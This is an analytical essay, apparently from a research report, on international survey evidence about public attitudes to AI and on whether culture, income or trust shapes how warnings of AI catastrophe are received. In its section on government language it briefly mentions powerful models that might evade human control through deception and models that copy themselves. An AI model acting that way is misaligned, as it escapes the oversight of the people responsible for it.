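Pew's South Korean result conflicts with the 2025 figures in Stanford HAI's report, in which over 60% of South Koreans expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. The questions differed and the surveys were a year apart, but neither seems enough to reverse such a large majority. Pew's figure is probably more reliable, because the text and chart in Stanford's report don't match. If so, Americans and South Koreans may not differ much about jobs, which supports the case for a common message.

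Many people have not heard enough about AI to have a settled view. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 28% of people across 18 middle-income countries had heard nothing about it, compared with 9% in high-income countries. A campaigner would have to explain to these people what AI is before telling them that it is unsafe.

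Optimism is also common. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern. In Public First's poll, Nigerians were the most likely on balance to expect AI to benefit society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

People who are optimistic about AI can also want safety. In most of the seven countries in the Swedish experiment, respondents leaned towards seeing AI as an opportunity, and in most of them they still clearly preferred safety. Britain had the strongest preference for safety of the seven. Yet The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that among Britons aged 18 to 24, positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones by 46 points in 2026, down from 62 in 2023. But China was the most optimistic of the seven countries and had the weakest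 preference for safety, so enough optimism may weaken demand for safety.

### From a preference to a message

None of these studies tested a message. Everyone in the Swedish experiment read the same balanced introductions, and only the proposals varied, so the results show which rules people prefer but not how a warning would affect them.

Agreement may even limit what a message can achieve. A Briton who already wants AI regulated for safety can't become much more supportive, so a message would have to make the issue more important to her or get her to act, and the experiment measured neither effect.

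It is also unclear how much people would give up for safety, because none of the proposals required them to accept a slower economy or let a foreign competitor get ahead. An industry spokesman would raise both in a real debate. On the 7-point rating scale, changing a proposal's purpose from innovation to safety raised its score by only about 0.2 points, and innovation proposals still scored above the midpoint on average. Many respondents were therefore choosing between two things they approved of. Respondents also picked the proposal listed first 56% of the time. The order was random, so this does not bias the comparison between safety and innovation, but it suggests that many of the choices were not firmly held.

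The word "regulation" may also have raised support for safety. Many people probably think regulation exists to prevent harm, and would find a regulation to promote innovation a little odd. The same people might have put innovation first if they had been asked how the government should spend a research budget.

The most serious gap is that it is unclear what people understood by safety. The introductions mentioned job losses, biased policing, invasions of privacy and attack drones, but not advanced AI escaping human control in general or killing large numbers of people. A German thinking of facial recognition and a South African thinking of call-centre jobs could both choose "people's safety against AI harms" with different dangers in mind. A campaigner who wants to warn about catastrophe has to name it at some point, and these results do not show how people will respond when she does.

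Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier and less predictable preferred safety more strongly. She might find this encouraging, but it doesn't show that raising the perceived risk raises the demand for safety. The researchers did not randomly assign people to see more or less risk, so a third factor could explain both. For instance, people who distrust technology companies may see more risk in AI and also want more protection from it.

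### What a defender can answer

Even without the claim about persuasion, a defender of the single message can argue that an appeal to safety is unlikely to meet a hostile majority. People did not significantly prefer innovation in any of the seven countries. Support also looks broad within the countries where researchers have examined it. *UK Compass*, a 2026 study that surveyed 2,774 British adults, found that respondents overwhelmingly favoured more active regulation and that views were broadly consistent across demographic groups. Stanford HAI reports that concern about too little regulation of AI outweighs concern about too much in every American state.

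This smaller claim depends on what the message asks for. The Social Europe commentary *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* concludes that the public wants rules rather than bans, based on a survey of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave a neutral answer about AI's merits or said they didn't know. A call for safeguards probably suits these people better than a call to stop building AI, which is what some campaigners want.

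The defender can also say that a campaign doesn't always need to change public opinion. If the public already wants something that the law does not provide, a campaigner can take that demand to politicians. In the experiment, the least popular combination was regulation aimed at innovation, developed by firms at the national level, which Lundgren and Tallberg compare to the current American approach. The most popular was safety rules made by governments and agreed internationally. An American campaigner could show these results to a legislator without first persuading any voters, although the legislator may reasonably ask how many people would vote on the issue. Legislators may also be less receptive than the public, since people with a degree, a high income and a professional or managerial job preferred safety by 8.5 points less than people with none of these.

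Another argument is that attitudes to AI vary much more within countries than between them. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed answers from roughly 42,000 adults in 29 countries about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The survey didn't ask about catastrophic risk, but if the same pattern holds there, campaigners should perhaps worry less about adapting their message to each country and more about which people within it they are addressing.

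But countries can differ widely even when country explains only a small share of the variation in individual answers. Suppose 40% of people are worried in one country and 60% in another of the same size. Country then accounts for just 4% of the variation, because both countries contain many worried and many unworried people. A campaigner would still notice the 20-point gap. In the survey, the share worried about AI taking over jobs ranged from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines. Dreksler and colleagues' claim that attitudes vary significantly between cultures is therefore compatible with Bautista and colleagues' claim that most of the variation lies within countries.

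The best practical argument for a single message is that writing and testing a separate one for each country is expensive. A small organisation may do better with one decent message than with seven untested ones. Defenders of a single message can fairly ask critics for experiments in which a message tailored to a country beats a plain appeal to safety. But to show that their own message changes minds in several countries, they would have to rely on experiments about other subjects or run a new one. China would be the hardest place for the message to succeed, because the existing preference for safety there gives them almost nothing to build on.

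## The case that national traditions decide how a warning is heard

Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment wanted AI regulated but hardly cared whether the rules served safety or innovation, while Britons clearly preferred safety. Some researchers would attribute this difference to culture. They think people interpret a warning through what their society already believes about machines, experts and the state, so the same warning can sound sensible in Britain and strange in China. If they are right, campaigners need to change their argument for each country as well as translate it.

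Most of the evidence for this view concerns older technologies. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI. Only about a tenth compared several countries, and hardly any dealt with artificial general intelligence, the kind of system that warnings of catastrophe are usually about.

### Dangers that suit a way of life

The best-known cultural theory of risk comes from *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They started from the fact that people face more dangers than they can worry about. In one of their examples, retold in a 1982 review in The New York Review of Books, a people in Zaire suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning as the dangers to act on. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that every group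 selects which dangers to worry about, and tends to pick those that help it stay together and defend its way of life.

For example, the Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that anyone who ate vegetables and then drank milk too soon would harm the cows. The belief was false, but it was useful to the Hima. Neighbouring farmers ate vegetables, so the rule barred them from keeping cattle and left the Hima in charge of the herds.

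Later researchers usually distinguish four outlooks, called hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism. Suppose a campaigner says that companies are racing to build machines they cannot control. An egalitarian already distrusts big corporations, and so has a reason to believe the campaigner. Someone with a hierarchical outlook may worry more that the proper authorities are losing control. An individualist may suspect that the warning is an excuse for the state to interfere, and a fatalist may agree with it completely but do nothing.

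All four people could live on the same street, so the theory predicts disagreement within countries at least as much as between them. It supports a claim about nations only if some outlooks are much more common in some countries than in others. In Social Thought's interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, Wildavsky took his examples from American politics. He guessed that 95% of nuclear engineers and physicists thought nuclear power safe enough, while 99% of people in groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists opposed it. He concluded that knowledge does not decide which risks people accept. But his figures would look much the same if people chose their jobs and campaigns according to what they already thought of nuclear power.

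Douglas and Wildavsky also argued that voluntary protest groups easily fall apart, and that a shared belief in "global, irreversible damage" helps to prevent this. A sceptic could say the same of organisations that warn of extinction from AI. But a belief can be both useful to a group and true. The New York Review's critic made this point about pollution, which does make people ill, whereas a herder who eats vegetables does not harm his cows. He also noted that public fear of nuclear weapons had grown during a new arms race, which explained the timing better than anthropology could. Alarm about AI may likewise grow because AI systems have become more capable.

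### Nuclear power as a danger and as development

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the politics of science at Harvard, has a theory that applies more directly to nations. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, which she wrote with Kim and Sperling, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a picture of social life and order that centres on new science and technology. A government that shares such a picture builds it into laws, budgets and institutions, so the picture can outlast the people who first held it.

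*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control unless contained. In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development", that nuclear power would help build the nation. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these ideas led the two countries to respond very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and to the anti-nuclear movement.

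If the same ideas carry over to AI, Americans should find a warning about runaway machines easy to understand, because their government has described a dangerous technology this way before. South Koreans may hear the same warning as opposition to national progress. A campaigner in Seoul might do better to say that South Korea can build a successful AI industry only if the technology is safe.

The surveys fit this prediction, since far fewer South Koreans than Americans are mainly concerned about AI. But a suitable tradition is easy to find once the survey results are in. Worry about AI is fairly low in Japan, and writers explain this by pointing to friendly robots. If worry had been high, they could have pointed to the two atomic bombings and the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Because a cultural theory could have explained either result, the actual result gives it little support.

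Not everyone in South Korea shared the national vision. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* examines Buan, a rural town where residents argued over a proposed nuclear waste site between 2003 and 2005, and finds that national policy left little room for what local people wanted. In *The contested politics of the Asian atom*, Park and Sovacool studied four nuclear sites in South Korea and Japan, two countries that stayed committed to nuclear power after Fukushima. They assume that nuclear facilities tend to be built in remote and poor communities. If so, some of the apparent national acceptance may only reflect that the people who bore the risk had little power to refuse it.

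Germany reacted to Fukushima differently from Japan. It decided within months to give up nuclear power and closed its last reactors in April 2023, although the accident happened on the other side of the world. Germany had had a large anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, so the disaster confirmed what many Germans already believed. How people respond to warnings about AI may likewise depend on what campaigners in their country have said for years before an accident.

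### Genetically modified crops and who counts as an expert

Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) compared how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with biotechnology. She argued that each country has its own habits for testing scientific claims before acting on them, which she called its civic epistemology. Americans tend to expect open conflict between rival experts, often in court, and to trust numbers and formal analysis. The British rely more on experienced people with a record of public service, and Germans on committees of representatives from the relevant institutions.

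These habits would affect how people respond to a warning about AI, even if the facts in it were the same in every country. If prominent scientists published an open letter, Americans might argue over who paid the scientists and what they have to gain. Germans might ask why no official commission had reached the same conclusion.

The three countries also disagreed about what they were regulating. American regulators mostly looked at the product. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said it would judge food from genetically modified plants by the same standards as other food, because the method did not in itself make the food dangerous. Britain treated the process of genetic modification as a possible source of unfamiliar hazards. In Germany, where the Nazi past made any state interest in genetics suspect, the argument extended to the whole programme of research and its place in society.

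The European Union adopted rules that applied to a crop because of how it was made. It approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, while American farmers planted them widely. An American and a European official could therefore read the same laboratory results and disagree about whether they were enough to approve a crop.

Wildavsky's interview gives the most confident version of the American case. He said that even the harshest critics thought an accident with genetically engineered organisms very unlikely, while the benefits were large and near. He called his approach "trial and error", as opposed to the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until it is guaranteed harmless. He accepted prevention when people know what will happen and the remedy would do no more harm than the danger itself. Otherwise, he thought, societies become safer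 by getting richer, learning from small failures and keeping resources ready for unforeseen dangers.

People who warn of extinction from AI can reply that trial and error only works if people survive the error and can correct it. This is a good reply, but it depends on showing that the first serious failure could be irreversible. A campaigner who complains only that AI hasn't been proven safe is asking for trial without error, and someone who thinks like Wildavsky will reject that.

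Europe's greater caution in the dispute over crops does not extend to every risk. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), by Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, compared European and American rules on many hazards and found that each side was stricter about some of them. Europe was stricter about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about fine particles in the air and about blood donors who might have caught the human form of mad cow disease while living in Europe. The researchers also drew 100 risks at random from a list of almost 3,000. They found that the two were about equally precautionary on average between 1970 and 2004, with a slight shift towards greater European precaution in the later years.

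The random sample matters because anyone can support either stereotype with well-chosen examples. Europe was stricter on genetically modified crops, for instance, but we can't infer from that one hazard how Europeans will respond to a warning about AI. The study was also about regulation, which depends on industries, courts and chance events as well as public fears.

### How governments and experts describe the danger

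Observers often say that Americans talk about extinction and control, Europeans about precaution and rights, the Chinese about controllable development, and the Japanese about living with robots. Official documents partly support this.

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI singled out powerful models that might, among other dangers, evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The US government's official language on AI changed in less than fifteen months, too quickly for the national culture to have changed with it.

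The European Union's AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. But its preamble also mentions models that copy themselves and the difficulty of keeping AI in line with human intentions. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023.

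China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country a world centre of AI innovation by 2030 while keeping the technology safe and controllable. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects later statements that combine these two aims. In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang hoped AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a Pandora's box. China's ambassador told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and people must be able to press a stop button. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent a loss of control.

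Some Chinese scientists go further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Center for AI Safety's statement and told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. The computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned of "existential risks" from models that learn to deceive people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants countries to cooperate on this danger, chose these quotations to show that China might, so we can't tell from them how typical such remarks are. They do show that a warning about losing control of AI would not sound foreign to Chinese officials.

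The Japanese government's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) warns against a society in which people depend too much on AI or in which AI controls their behaviour. It contains little about friendship with machines. Japan also chaired the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, when the group issued a code of conduct asking developers to look out for models that replicate themselves.

Officials in all four places have different hopes for AI and propose different remedies, but they have all talked about losing control of it. A campaigner addressing governments could use this as common ground. Official language is a poor guide to what the public thinks, however, because few people read government documents.

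### Japan and its robots

The idea that Japanese people are especially fond of robots comes largely from films, engineers and remarks about religion. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) opens with the Japanese film *Sayonara* (2015), in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman after a nuclear disaster. The paper contrasts it with *The Terminator* and *Her*, and suggests that many Americans imagine a sharp boundary between people and machines, and so find a machine that crosses it frightening. It also quotes a remark that in Japan "we can always see a deity inside an object".

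Films are weak evidence of what a nation believes. Americans also made *WALL-E*, about a lovable robot, and the Japanese film *Ghost in the Shell* has a program that escapes its makers.

Surveys have given the claim little support. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from universities and half from online communities for owners and fans of Sony's robot dog, Aibo, so they did not represent their countries. But with so many robot enthusiasts in the sample, Japanese fondness for robots should have been easy to detect.

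Karl MacDorman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (2009), which compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots. But on a test of how quickly people linked words and pictures, both groups associated humans more strongly with pleasant things and robots more strongly with weapons.

These studies are old and small, and they are about robots. A person may like a robot dog but fear a system that runs on a distant server. Pew's 2025 survey is more relevant. Most Japanese respondents chose its middle answer, so Japan's low level of worry looks more like mixed feelings than affection. Campaigners there probably shouldn't assume that their audience loves machines and resents criticism of them.

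### What people in different cultures want from AI

Ge and colleagues also ran surveys, which are among the few direct tests of a cultural theory of AI. They distinguish two views of the self. People with an independent view see themselves as separate from their surroundings and want to shape them. People with an interdependent view see themselves as part of their surroundings and are more willing to adjust to them. Earlier research associated the independent view with European Americans, the interdependent view with Chinese people, and a mixture of the two with African Americans.

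In a pilot study, 373 participants chose from seven pictures in which the sizes of the arrows showed how much the person and the environment should influence each other. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 gave the person the most influence, European Americans averaged 4.5, African Americans 4.2 and Chinese respondents 3.6.

The main study had 348 new participants. Each read about one useful application, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors endangered species. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to control the AI and to feel connected with it. They also chose between pairs of features for an ideal system, and the percentages below are derived from the average scores for those choices.

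| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| AI should have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| AI should have feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| AI should interact on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Group membership explained only 5% of the variation in how important people found control, compared with 17% for connection. Chinese respondents still considered control important. A warning that people may lose control of AI therefore appeals to something that matters in both countries, though perhaps less in China.

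The features people wanted in an ideal system differed more. Most Chinese respondents wanted AI to have autonomy and feelings, so a warning that AI is developing a will of its own may frighten them less unless the campaigner explains what the AI might do with it. But the survey asked about an ideal system, and a person who wants a kind, independent machine can still fear a hostile one. Respondents who saw "autonomy" in a list of features may also have taken it as a sign of better technology.

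The study is weaker as evidence that culture caused these differences. The people who chose the pictures were not the people who described their ideal AI, so Ge and colleagues could not check whether those with a more interdependent view wanted more autonomous systems. The Chinese participants were on average nearly nine years younger than the European Americans, and 70% of them were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The differences in answers remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI, but they acknowledge that the samples may have differed in other ways. The surveys also used different languages, and the researchers did not show that the questions worked the same way in both.

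### Adding AI to a traffic camera

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, used a design that deals better with people's habits in answering surveys. They analysed responses from 601 people in China, Europe and the United States, each of whom judged three kinds of traffic surveillance. In the first, human operators watched the footage. In the second, AI analysed it and identified offenders. The third also displayed offenders' faces, names and ID numbers on a public screen. Participants rated their acceptance of each system from 1 to 7, and the risk that it would misuse or mishandle their data.

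| | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance: human operators | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Acceptance: AI | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Acceptance: AI with public shaming | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Perceived risk: human operators | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Perceived risk: AI | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Perceived risk: AI with public shaming | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

People in Europe, the United States and China accepted ordinary cameras about equally. Adding AI lowered acceptance by roughly one point in Europe and the United States but not in China. If Chinese respondents tended to give high ratings to everything, they should have rated ordinary cameras higher too, so the difference probably reflects something about AI.

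A campaigner could conclude that the word "AI" makes a familiar system seem riskier in Europe and the United States, but that in China she would have to explain what had become more dangerous. Europeans and Americans gave very similar answers, and Europeans were slightly more accepting of the AI cameras, which is another reason to doubt that Europeans are always more cautious than Americans.

Whether tradition explains the Chinese result is less clear. Wang and colleagues mention collectivism but also suggest that people in China are used to AI in payments and policing, and they tested neither explanation. Someone who passes AI cameras every day may see little difference between the first two systems. Such familiarity can develop within a few years, and the similar ratings for ordinary cameras suggest that national differences may fade as a technology becomes routine. Some Chinese respondents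 may also have hesitated to criticise surveillance by the authorities.

The researchers recruited people partly through personal contacts, so the samples may not represent the three populations. The risk they measured was misuse of data, which is very different from a catastrophe.

### How much culture explains

Critics of cultural theory have long complained that it explains very little about individuals. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris asked 1,022 people in France about their cultural outlook and about 20 social and environmental risks. Outlook accounted for at most 6% of the variation in how they saw any one risk. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg puts the figure at about 5%, compared with about 20% for properties of the hazard, such as how dreadful or unfamiliar it seems. He questioned the theory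 again in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), after testing it in a survey.

Defenders can answer that the questionnaires measure culture badly. Suppose 60% of the variation in people's outlook scores and 70% of the variation in their risk ratings reflects real differences, and the rest is noise. If outlook truly explained 14% of the variation in risk ratings, the data would show only about 6% (0.14 × 0.6 × 0.7). Better questions might therefore more than double the figure, but outlook would still leave most of the variation unexplained. Oppong's *On the Issue of Cultural Influence on Risk Perception* disputes Sjöberg's conclusion, using new data and a different method of analysis.

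National averages hide most of this individual variation, so they may correlate closely with a national culture score that is almost useless for predicting what any one person thinks. A campaigner preparing to meet forty people should find out about those people instead of relying on the score.

Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, accepts the main idea of Douglas and Wildavsky but measures the outlooks of individuals. This is more useful to a campaigner, who can look for egalitarians and individualists in every country and write for each. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) draws on research that similarly recommends finding distinct audiences before writing messages, rather than addressing an imaginary average citizen.

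Ge and colleagues' results also show that treating a nation as one culture is risky. African Americans and European Americans differed by about half a point on how important it was to feel connected with AI, which is over 40% of the gap between European Americans and Chinese respondents. A message based on "American culture" would have been based on only one group of Americans. Europe is not uniform either, since France kept its nuclear power stations and Germany closed them.

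None of these studies measured the effect of giving people a warning about catastrophe, but a fairly simple experiment could. Researchers would randomly assign people in the United States and South Korea to read a message about containing a runaway technology, a message about safety as a condition of national development, or no message. If Jasanoff and Kim's history is a good guide to AI, the containment message should have the larger effect in the United States and the development message in South Korea. If the same message did better in both countries, campaigners could use it in both. Even the predicted result would not prove that national tradition was responsible, because the two countries also differ in the work people do and how much they trust their governments.

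## The case that income, jobs and trust in government matter more than culture

Some commentators think income, work and trust in government explain much of what look like cultural differences in attitudes to AI. In their view, people welcome AI because they expect it to make them better off, trust the state to manage the change, or fear being left behind.

If they are right, campaigners need to follow economic and political news, because a recession or a scandal can change people's circumstances within a year or two, while a tradition may take generations to change.

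### Rich countries and poorer ones

In its 2026 survey, Pew Research Center compared 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones. The table shows the median percentage in each group.

| | High-income | Middle-income |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50 | 27 |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 55 | 36 |
| Not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22 | 34 |
| Expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor | 35 | 22 |
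| More concerned than excited about AI | 40 | 31 |
| More excited than concerned | 14 | 13 |

People in richer countries were clearly more pessimistic about jobs and inequality. Some of that gap, but probably not most of it, exists because more people in poorer countries had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, roughly 71% in the high-income group and 55% in the middle-income group expected job losses.

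National income was much less closely related to concern and excitement. Fear for jobs is not enough to make a country's people among the most worried about AI. South Koreans are about as likely as Americans to expect job losses, yet Pew Research Center found that 61% were equally concerned and excited and another 21% were mainly excited.

In many countries, people who have heard the most about AI are more optimistic about it. Among Germans who had heard a lot, 26% were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. This is evidence against a simpler explanation for why people in poorer countries are calmer. Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?* suggests that they don't know what AI can do. The United States fits that explanation, because awareness and concern have risen together there. But if awareness had the same effect everywhere as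 it appears to have in Germany, richer countries would be the calmer ones.

Personal income raises the same difficulty. Ipsos (2026) reports that people with higher incomes are the least nervous about AI and the most positive, although more than a third of people at every income level fear that AI will replace their job within five years. People in rich countries therefore tend to worry more, even though richer individuals tend to worry less. Having money doesn't seem to make a person worried, so the explanation must be something else about rich countries, such as how many people have desk jobs or how much they have to lose.

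### Optimism about the economy and trust in government

The evidence about economic hope comes mainly from Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), a survey of 30 countries. Ipsos concluded that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks". The most excited countries, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people thought AI would benefit their economy.

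This evidence is weaker than it sounds because both questions were about AI. Someone who likes AI will probably say that it is exciting and that it will help the economy, whatever they think about the economy in general. A better test would compare excitement about AI with economic expectations from a survey that never mentioned AI.

The evidence on trust has the same weakness. In the same survey, an average of 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Ipsos also compared this trust with nervousness across countries, and describes the United States as an outlier with little trust and a lot of nervousness. But people may trust their government to regulate AI because they think AI is easy to regulate. Hindustan Times notes that people in Pakistan and Bangladesh were extremely confident in their country's ability to regulate AI, and interprets this as a sign that they know little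 about it.

*Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) reports a poll by Edelman, an American public relations company, in which 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. The figures don't measure trust in government, so they don't show that it makes people calm about AI. People who trust AI may also still worry about it. Brazilians were twice as likely as Americans to trust AI, but in Pew's 2025 survey they were almost as likely to be mainly concerned about it (48% and 50%).

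The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed people in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 72% of employees in emerging economies regularly used AI at work, compared with 49% in advanced ones. People who find AI useful may come to like it, but people who already like it are also more likely to try it. Biased online samples in poorer countries probably inflated the 72% figure.

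### Why thirty countries are not enough

Even a strong correlation between income and worry across 30 countries would not show whether wealth or culture explains the worry, because the two go together. Fourteen of Pew's 18 high-income countries are in Europe, the Americas or Australia, while 13 of its 18 middle-income countries are in Asia or Africa. A researcher who finds more worry in the high-income countries could attribute it to their incomes or to Western traditions.

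Suppose the correlation between wealth and some measure of culture is *r* = 0.8 across 30 countries. Then only 1 − *r*² = 36% of the variation in wealth is independent of culture, so data from these countries can separate the two effects about as well as data from 11 countries in which wealth and culture are unrelated (30 × 0.36). The equivalent number is probably even lower, because countries such as Australia, Canada and Britain share a language and much of their news, so they are not really separate cases.

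The few countries that are rich but not Western are therefore important for separating the effects of income and culture, but their results differ. South Koreans' expectations about jobs resemble those of people in other rich countries. In Singapore, which is very rich, fewer people expect job losses than its income would suggest. Singaporeans' trust in their government could explain this, but that trust could reflect either the government's competence or Singapore's cultural traditions.

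Changes over time are more informative, because they compare a country with itself. The share of people who were mainly concerned about AI rose in one year by 9 percentage points in Sweden, 8 in Poland, 7 in the Netherlands and 6 in Hungary. Traditions don't change that fast, and national income usually doesn't either, so neither explains the rise on its own. People may have been reacting to AI's progress or to news about it.

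Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 40% to 55%, and fear of AI taking jobs grew most in the same age group. Young Americans have much the same national traditions as their parents, but more of them are looking for a first job. This fits the economic explanation well, although young people also get their news from different sources, which may explain some of the change.

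Researchers could also compare regions of one country that share a language, a government and a school system but have had different economic histories, or study people who move from China to the United States. If these migrants soon think about AI as their American neighbours do, circumstances probably matter more than tradition, but tradition probably matters more if their American-born children still answer like people in China. Migrants are not typical of the country they left, so researchers would need to know what they thought before they moved.

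### Optimism and fear in China

China is the most important case because nearly every survey finds people there unusually positive about AI. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, according to a New York Times report quoted in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). In *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, Wei (2026) first points to the two groups' different economic outlooks and job prospects.

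But many Chinese people are worried about their own jobs. The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) describes a Beijing business school's 2025 survey of some 11,800 professionals, in which 85.5% said they might lose their jobs to AI within three years. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* reports that nearly 80% of people interviewed by the Tencent Research Institute feared AI would devalue their skills. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in Britain, a much more pessimistic country, were worried about AI's economic effects. The questions and samples differ too much to rank the two countries, but good job prospects can hardly be the main reason for Chinese optimism.

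Current AI threatens a programmer's job more than a bricklayer's, so the kind of work people do may partly explain why some countries worry about AI more than others. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72% of workers in China have jobs that require them to be physically present, compared with 47% in the United States. The estimate is rough, but the large share of in-person work could explain why office workers in China are alarmed while the country as a whole is not.

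### The layoffs of the 1990s

An essay in the magazine Asterisk offers a less cheerful explanation. In the late 1990s the Chinese government closed, merged or shrank many state-owned companies. By the end of 1999, over 24 million people had lost state-sector jobs, and the layoffs hit the industrial northeast hardest. In one district of the city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. They lost much more than a wage, because their employers had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare.

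The government offered allowances, training and tax breaks, but the money was often too little or never arrived. One local official stole subsidies meant for 556 laid-off workers. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, in the south, grew almost eightfold in ten years. According to the essay, people concluded that nobody can stop a major economic change and that the state will not rescue those who miss it. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this a "last bus" mentality. People rushed to learn English around 2000 and programming in the 2010s, and in 2023 more than 250,000 paid for basic courses on AI.

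On this account, a woman in Shenyang may tell a pollster that AI is beneficial because she believes she has no choice but to use it. The essay reinterprets existing polls without a new survey, so it doesn't prove that many people think this way. But it separates two explanations for favorable answers that are easy to confuse. People may be relaxed about AI because they trust the state to manage change, or they may feel they have to adopt it quickly because they expect no help from the state.

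The essay also suggests a test. If the layoffs shaped people's attitudes, northeasterners who are enthusiastic about AI should be more afraid of becoming obsolete than equally enthusiastic people in the Pearl River Delta. But the essay adds that the "last bus" mentality has since spread across China, so its explanation could be defended whether or not the regions differed. Researchers would need to decide beforehand which result would count against it. They would also have to account for the many people who have left the northeast, who may have been the most ambitious.

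A large Chinese survey confirms that hope and fear about AI go together. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with 10,294 adults across 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated AI's benefits at 5.0 on average and its risks at 4.5. People who saw more risk were also slightly more willing to accept AI, even after the study adjusted for how well they understood it. The "last bus" theory would predict this, but the correlation is only 0.11, so perceived risk accounts for about 1% of the variation in acceptance.

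These results leave out more than a third of the people interviewed, mostly because they answered "don't know" to important questions. The survey also measured trust in automated technology, so it can't show whether trust in the government makes people calmer.

### What elite students thought

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua, China's two leading universities, in April 2024. The students ranked AI last among the most likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Yet 85.3% wanted the government to regulate AI. The published abstract gives this figure as 31%, a misprint of 85.31%.

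Neither result is unique to China. American adults also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked them nearly the same question in 2023, and 70% wanted federal regulation. The 85.3% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many students would want the government to regulate any other new technology. The students had to give an account name to be paid, so some may have chosen the politically safe answer.

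Other answers differed. Only 35% of the students supported a six-month pause on large AI systems, compared with 51% to 61% of Americans in polls a year earlier. But the students seemed more worried about AI in their daily lives. About 49% had little or no worry, compared with 72% of American adults. When the students ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second most first-place votes, after surveillance. Students could evidently think AI was unlikely to cause extinction and still consider extinction one of its most troubling risks.

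These students are far more privileged than most people in China, so Corvino and Li's results are more useful for thinking about future officials and engineers than about the Chinese public. AI has also changed a great deal since 2024.

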